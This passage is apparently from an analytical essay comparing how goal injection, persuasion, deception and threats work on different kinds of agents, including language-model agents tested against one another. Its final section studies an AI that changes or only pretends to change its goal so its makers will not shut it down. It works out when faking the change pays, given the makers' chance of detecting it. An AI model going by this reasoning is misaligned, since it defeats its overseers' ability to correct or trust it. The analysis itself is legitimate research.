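The researchers did not randomly assign which posts each agent saw, so these links may not all be causal. Agents closer to a persuader in the network also started with opinions closer to its own. With one persuader, opinions moved towards it even though the number of its posts that an agent saw predicted almost nothing, which is harder to explain. The software also gave each agent a persona based on its current opinion, which may have reinforced any movement already under way.

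More connections did not always help a persuader. In the densest of the five networks, 22% to 52% of agents moved towards a lone persuader, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser networks. With two persuaders, more agents moved towards the supporting side in the densest network than in the others. Only one network was this dense, so something other than its density may explain these differences.

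The agents rarely said that they had changed their minds. They openly reversed their position in 0.18% of messages and softened it in 12.4%, even though their measured opinions often moved much further. Most of their early messages echoed the persuaders' style of argument, whether or not their opinions had moved. To find out who had influenced whom, the researchers had to ask each agent for its opinion repeatedly and record which posts it had seen.

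## Which kinds of mind are open to which route

How well each route works depends on the target's design. The table compares seven kinds of mind and marks each entry as theory, measured or conjecture. "Theory" means the entry follows from the definition of that kind of mind, so it applies to a real system only as far as the system fits the definition. "Measured" means someone has tested the entry on people, states or programs. Everything else is conjecture. A planner here is an agent that follows the expected-utility formula and causal decision theory.

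| Kind of mind | Goal injection | Persuasion | Deception | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with fixed, editable goals | Open, though it resists edits it sees coming (theory) | Open about means, closed about ends (theory) | Open about means, closed about ends (theory) | Open (theory) |
| Planner with sealed goals | Closed, if the seal covers everything that defines the goal (theory) | Open about means, closed about ends (theory) | Open about means, closed about ends (theory) | Open (theory) |
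| Goal learner | Open, but the edit may wear off (theory) | Open about means and ends (theory) | Open about means and ends (theory) | Open, but less so while it is unsure what matters (theory) |
| Reinforcement learner | Open to whoever controls its rewards (theory) | Closed (theory) | Open to faked rewards (theory) | Closed to words, open to punishment (theory, and measured in simple games) |
| Updateless agent | Open to anyone who can overwrite its policy (conjecture) | Open about facts (theory) | Open about facts, but its policy can deter deceivers (theory) | Mostly closed to accurate predictors (theory) |
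| Human being | Open only to crude methods (conjecture) | Open (measured) | Open (measured) | Open (measured, mainly between states) |
| Language-model agent | Open through weights, notes and messages (measured) | Open (measured) | Open (measured) | Uneven (measured) |

### Planners and goal learners

The planner with editable goals is B from the original machine example. All four routes could get B to lend, but evidence, whether genuine or forged, could not change the −12 itself.

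Preventing A from changing B's values blocks goal injection but does not affect persuasion, deception or threats. The protection has to cover the concepts that define the goal as well as the number, since A might otherwise change what B counts as a lost machine.

An edit to a goal learner may not last. Suppose A raises B's probability that the owner wants the machine shared from 50% to 99.9%. The owner's messages are right 90% of the time, so each "keep it" message divides the odds by nine, and three of them bring the probability back below the 60% B needs to lend the machine. If A sets the probability to exactly 100%, no message can lower it, and B has in effect become a planner with a fixed goal.

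Genuine and forged messages can both change what a goal learner is trying to achieve. Being unsure of its goal gives the learner some protection against threats, because it may not know whether the threatened harm matters. Suppose A threatens B with a penalty of 5 unless B accepts a loss of 2. If B thinks there is only a 50% chance that its owner would mind the penalty, the expected penalty is 2.5, and the credibility A needs rises from 40% to 80%. But A can also threaten the owner without B knowing. If A forces the owner to tell B "share it", A has coerced the owner and deceived B.

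### Learners that follow reward

The simplest reinforcement learner has no separate goal to edit. The closest equivalent to goal injection is controlling its rewards, which determ​ine what it learns to do. Arguments don't affect it, and faked rewards work as well as real ones because it has no concept of what a reward stands for. An announced threat has no effect until the learner has experienced the punishment.

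Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested how far one agent can steer another that learns by reinforcement learning. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, played simple games in episodes of 20 rounds, and could choose moves but not talk. Reinforcement learning updated one copy, the learner, after every episode, and the other, the shaper, only after each series of five episodes, so the shaper's reward reflected how its play had changed the learner.

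In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up cheating each other and got 1 a round each. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper got 3.96 a round and the learner got 0.10. The learner kept cooperating while the shaper cheated, although it could have got at least 1 a round by always cheating. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally cheated more and more.

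This doesn't look much like a threat, since giving in to a threat is supposed to be better for the target than refusing. It is closer to deception, because the early rounds taught the learner to expect rewards that the shaper later withheld, though it is doubtful whether the learner had beliefs in any useful sense. The game of Chicken was a clearer case of steering by punishment. Early in training, the shaper almost entirely stopped swerving, and the learner learned to give way, much as in implicit extortion. The shaper got 2.98 and the learner 1.01, whereas two ordinary learners averaged 2 each.

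Shaping could also help the learner. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but each can safely settle for a hare. Pairs without a shaper mostly settled for hares and averaged 1.30 each, while in pairs with a shaper both players got 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model and games with two moves, so it is unclear how well shaping would work on larger models or in richer settings.

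### Updateless agents

An updateless agent's main advantage is that it can refuse threats from anyone who predicts it accurately enough. It still responds to evidence, because its policy sets out what to do in each situation it might meet. If the policy is to lend to borrowers with a good reference, a genuine reference will get it to lend, and so will a forged one that it can't tell from a genuine one.

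However, the agent can choose its policy with forgers in mind. In the earlier example of forged loan records, neither side could gain by changing its behaviour when B checked 80% of records and 25% were forgeries, and B gained an average of 2.5 per record. If forgers can predict B's policy, an updateless B can do better by adopting a policy of checking slightly more than 80%. Forging then no longer pays, so every record is genuine, and B gains about 3.6 per record after paying for the checks. An ordinary planner couldn't keep to this policy, because it would stop checking once the forgeries stopped, and forgers would know that.

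It is less clear how an updateless agent would respond to goal injection. It would probably have a policy of resisting edits that looked bad by its original values. But the agent has to store that policy somewhere, and an influencer who can overwrite it can remove the resistance.

### People and language-model agents

Nobody can write a chosen goal directly into a human brain. Drugs, surgery and indoctrination can change what people want, but they are crude and change much else. There is much better evidence that people can be persuaded. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) cites experiments in which text written by language models influenced people's beliefs about conspiracies. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced such beliefs. In Jin and colleagues'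 disclosure experiment, people were too trusting of senders who withheld bad news. Threats can also work on people, as when someone hands a wallet to a robber, but most of the systematic evidence on threats comes from disputes between states.

Developers can change a language-model agent's behaviour by fine-tuning it. By talking to an agent, outsiders have also changed the text files that held its instructions. Experiments show that both kinds of access are possible, but they rarely test whether the agent ends up with a new goal.

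Both persuasion and deception worked on the agents in Smith and colleagues' review settings, but it was sometimes hard to tell which was responsible. In runs where the influencer was told to deceive, targets approved 43% of requests when it made a false claim and 27% when it didn't. The gap was wide in privacy reviews (48% compared with 16%) but almost absent in code reviews (48% compared with 44%). Most of the code approvals without a false claim rested partly on statements that the influencer had no way of knowing were true, such as which traffic reached a server, and the target then repeated these as fact. The graders did not count these statements as false because the documents neither supported nor contradicted them.

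The same targets usually recognized open threats as threats and disregarded them. Smith and colleagues conclude that a model's resistance to open pressure gives little assurance that it will resist deception. When Gemini 3.1 Pro threatened Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the privacy review, the threats even backfired.

Other models have given in to threats they had no reason to mind. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from their training text. People seldom threaten to do something unless they think the target would mind. If someone in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread, the reader can guess that the target has some reason to fear salty bread. A model that predicts text well may make the same guess even when the threat is pointless.

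### Levin's axis of persuadability

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the biologist Michael Levin (2022) proposes a single scale for comparing minds, the "axis of persuadability", which orders systems by the kind of tool that changes their behaviour most efficiently. A mechanical clock is at one end because people can change it only by altering its parts. A thermostat comes next because changing its set point, the temperature it tries to maintain, is enough. Animals are further along because people can train them with rewards and punishments. Humans are at the far end because a good argument may change their plans and values.

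An influencer needs to know less about the workings of a thermostat than of a clock, and less still about those of an animal. A clock repairer has to understand the mechanism. Someone who adjusts a thermostat must be able to read and change the set point, but needn't know how the thermostat reaches it. An animal trainer doesn't even need to know where the animal stores its goals, because the animal revises them itself. Levin gives the example of getting a pigeon to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts. A trainer can do this with rewards, but doing it by reading and controlling the pigeon's neurons is far beyond present methods.

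This explains why influencers so often leave a target's goals alone. If B can follow an argument, A can show it a loan record and let B work out the consequences, which is much easier than finding and editing the −12. It also explains why a small signal can have a large effect on a sophisticated mind. Levin mentions sceptical or existential arguments that leave people depressed or even suicidal, as happened to Jacques when he lost his faith. Such arguments can't affect a clock because it can't understand them.

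Levin treats a system's place on the axis as an experimental question. Someone who places a thermostat too high will credit it with hopes that don't help predict what it does, and someone who places an animal too low will try to control every detail when training would have been enough. In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, he adds that influence at the high end runs both ways, because you have to be willing to let the other party change your mind. That describes a good conversation, but persuasion doesn't always require it, since a prosecutor can design an investigation to sway a judge without being open to persuasion himself.

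The axis is less useful for predicting which routes will work on a given mind. It ranks systems by the most efficient tool, but a mind that responds to argument usually responds to other tools too, as people do to rewards and drugs. Deception has no place of its own on the axis, because a forged record reaches B in the same way as a genuine one. An updateless agent and an ordinary planner may follow arguments equally well, yet the updateless agent refuses a threat that the planner gives in to. Sealing a planner's goals blocks goal injection without changing how intelligent the planner is.

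Efficiency also depends on the influencer. A developer who holds a model's weights may find it easiest to fine-tune the model, while an outsider may only be able to send it messages.

*Ensoul* (2023) suggests defining the axis separately for each goal. This would help with B, which listens to reasons about whether the machine will come back but not about whether losing it matters. Levin warns that the degree of cognition is not a single quantity and that the axis is not a ladder of evolutionary progress. A row of the table is more useful than a position on the axis to someone choosing a route or defending against one.

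### What it costs to close a route

Sealing an agent's goals keeps out its makers as well as strangers. If the makers got the goal wrong, they can no longer correct it. Let x be the chance that an outsider will inject a harmful goal into an unsealed agent, and H the harm this would do. Let w be the chance that the original goal is wrong, and M the harm of leaving it uncorrected. If the makers would otherwise find and fix the error, sealing is worthwhile only when

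x × H > w × M

If an injected goal and a mistaken one would be equally harmful, and their chances are 2% and 10%, then sealing B's goals so that no one can change them causes five times as much expected harm as it prevents. The makers could instead allow only themselves to change B's goals. But A could persuade, deceive or threaten the makers, and so may be able to change B's goals through them.

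Hiding an agent's workings makes it harder for a threatener to find out what penalty would move it, but it also makes the agent's own threats and promises harder to believe. Suppose B asks A to do a repair that costs A 2 and promises to pay 3 afterwards. A should agree only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pay. If A can read B's program and see that B will pay, both gain. If A can't, and has no other reason to trust B, there may be no deal. If B could show its program but chooses not to, others may assume the worst, as lenders do when a borrower won't show its records.

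An agent that visibly can't lie may also be unable to keep a secret, which can leave it worse off. Suppose the lock on B's shed is equally likely to be sound or broken. A thief who knows the lock is sound stays away, and one who knows it is broken takes the machine, so B loses 12. A thief who isn't sure takes a few tools from the yard, and B loses 2. If B visibly can't lie, it will tell the thief when the lock is sound, so its silence will reveal when the lock is broken. B then loses 6 on average, compared with 2 if nobody believes anything it says about the lock.

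Distrust protects an agent from false messages but slows its learning. Suppose B is again trying to find out whether its owner wants the machine shared. If B trusts the owner's messages, which are right 90% of the time, one "share it" moves the odds from even to 9 to 1. Now suppose B thinks each message has an even chance of being planted by A, who would always write "share it". The same message then moves the odds only to about 1.7 to 1, and B needs about four of them to become as confident as one trusted message would make it. The problem is worse if B thinks that A has planted either all of the messages or none. Two messages then bring the odds to about 1.8 to 1, and further ones lower them, because continued agreement makes it more likely that A wrote them all.

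Training can also make a model too cautious. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compares language models trained to resist bad persuasion, to accept good persuasion, or to do both. Models trained only to resist kept their right answers under pressure but became worse at accepting valid corrections. Only the combined training consistently improved both abilities.

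An agent that refuses everything resembling a threat will also turn down some good offers. Suppose A has been paying B 3 every month, and now says it will make the next payment only if B lends the machine, which still costs B 2 on average. If A would otherwise have kept paying, this is a threat, and B loses 2 by agreeing. If A was going to stop anyway, it is an offer, and B gains 1 by agreeing. Suppose also that B can't tell threats from offers, and that threateners predict its policy perfectly. Then B does better by refusing all such proposals than by accepting them all only if more than a third of the proposals it would get under a policy of accepting would be threats.

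Refusing to give in to a threat may harm people other than the target. Some influencers in Smith and colleagues' experiments used tools that raised the risk of harm to a named person, and targets still judged the request on its merits. Judging requests this way may be the best policy against threateners who can predict it, but it doesn't help the named person when a threatener carries out the threat anyway. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a commitment never to give in also harms the other party, whereas a surrogate goal need not.

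In 13% of its rejections after a threat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that approving under coercion would itself be a failure. If an agent strictly refused to approve anything under coercion, anyone could block a good request by attaching a threat to it. For example, A could stop B from lending to A's rival by threatening to harm B unless it made the loan. B can avoid this by making the decision it would have made without the threat.

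### When a threat changes a goal

An influencer can use one route to open another. For example, instead of demanding the machine, A can threaten B with a penalty unless B changes its own −12 to 0.

An agent may also change its goal before anyone demands it. Omohundro argued that agents would generally protect their goals, but he made an exception for an agent that could deter attackers by giving itself a visible desire for revenge. Some theorists have developed this into a broader argument about an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Its makers discover that it has become more capable than they intended, and they may switch it off. That would stop it from making paperclips, so it changes its goal to give equal weight to its makers' wishes. Later, because blackmailers could threaten to destroy paperclips, it gives itself a strong aversion to giving in.

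An AI that edits its own goal under pressure may have been coerced, depending on who is applying the pressure and why. If a gunman who can read the AI's goal threatens to destroy every paperclip unless it adopts his goal, and it complies, he has coerced the edit by Nozick's conditions. This isn't goal injection as defined here, because the AI makes the change itself and for a reason, but the new goal lasts as an injected one would. An agent that had merely obeyed the gunman would return to its old behaviour once he left, whereas the edited AI would still have his goal.

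The makers' case is less clear. If they would otherwise switch the AI off for their own safety, letting it run in exchange for a change of goal is an offer. If they would otherwise leave it running, and mention switching it off only to get the change, it is a threat. With the aversion to blackmail, the AI changes its goal to deter threats before anyone has made one, so it isn't responding to coercion. Bob would do the same if he could make himself too proud to pay Alice.

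A threat that demands a new goal has to be larger than one that demands a single act. Suppose B, once edited, would make ten loans, each a loss of 2 by its old values. If B foresees this, it will count the edit as a loss of 20, and a penalty of 5 won't be enough, however credible. But A needs to be credible only once, since B will go on lending after the threat has ended.

The argument for changing a goal works only if others can read the goal and treat the agent differently because of it. Otherwise, if some other way of behaving would produce more paperclips, the AI could behave that way and keep its goal. The makers leave the AI running because they can see that it now cares about what they want, and good behaviour alone might not reassure them.

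The argument depends on how well the makers can read the AI, because the AI would do better still by pretending to change its goal. Suppose it would make 100 million paperclips with its original goal, half as many with the shared goal, and none if its makers switched it off. If it pretends to change, it makes 100 million unless they find out. A real change is therefore better only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. If the makers insist on giving their own wishes so much weight that the AI would make only a third as many paperclips, the chance has to be above 67%. And if the makers know they couldn't detect pretence, a real change should do little to reassure them. We can't confidently apply the argument to current networks, because the methods for reading them aren't reliable enough.

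If the agent can bind itself to behave in a certain way, and others can verify this, it may also be able to reassure them without changing its goal. An updateless agent wouldn't need an aversion to blackmail, because it could already have a policy of refusing. Changing the goal makes most sense when nobody can list in advance all the behaviour that matters, so others have to rely on what the agent will want in situations they haven't foreseen.

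A series of such changes can also leave an agent with a goal it would originally have hated. Suppose the paperclip AI joins forces with an AI that wants staples, and both adopt a goal that gives half a point to each paperclip and each staple. Then a third AI, which likes staples and hates paperclips, threatens war unless both adopt its goal. A war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 staples, while giving in would lead to 300 staples and no paperclips. Under the shared goal, giving in scores 150 points and war scores 100, so they give in. The first AI now opposes paperclips, although each change looked good by the goal it had at the time.

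The AI could have guarded against this by accepting the shared goal only on condition that no later change could leave it worse off by the standard of its original goal. But its partner would have had less reason to trust it, because it could still have rejected changes that conflicted with its old goal. A verifiable seal against changes to its goals would have protected it from the third AI's demand, because there is no point in demanding a change that the target can't make. The seal would also have prevented it from adopting the shared goal.
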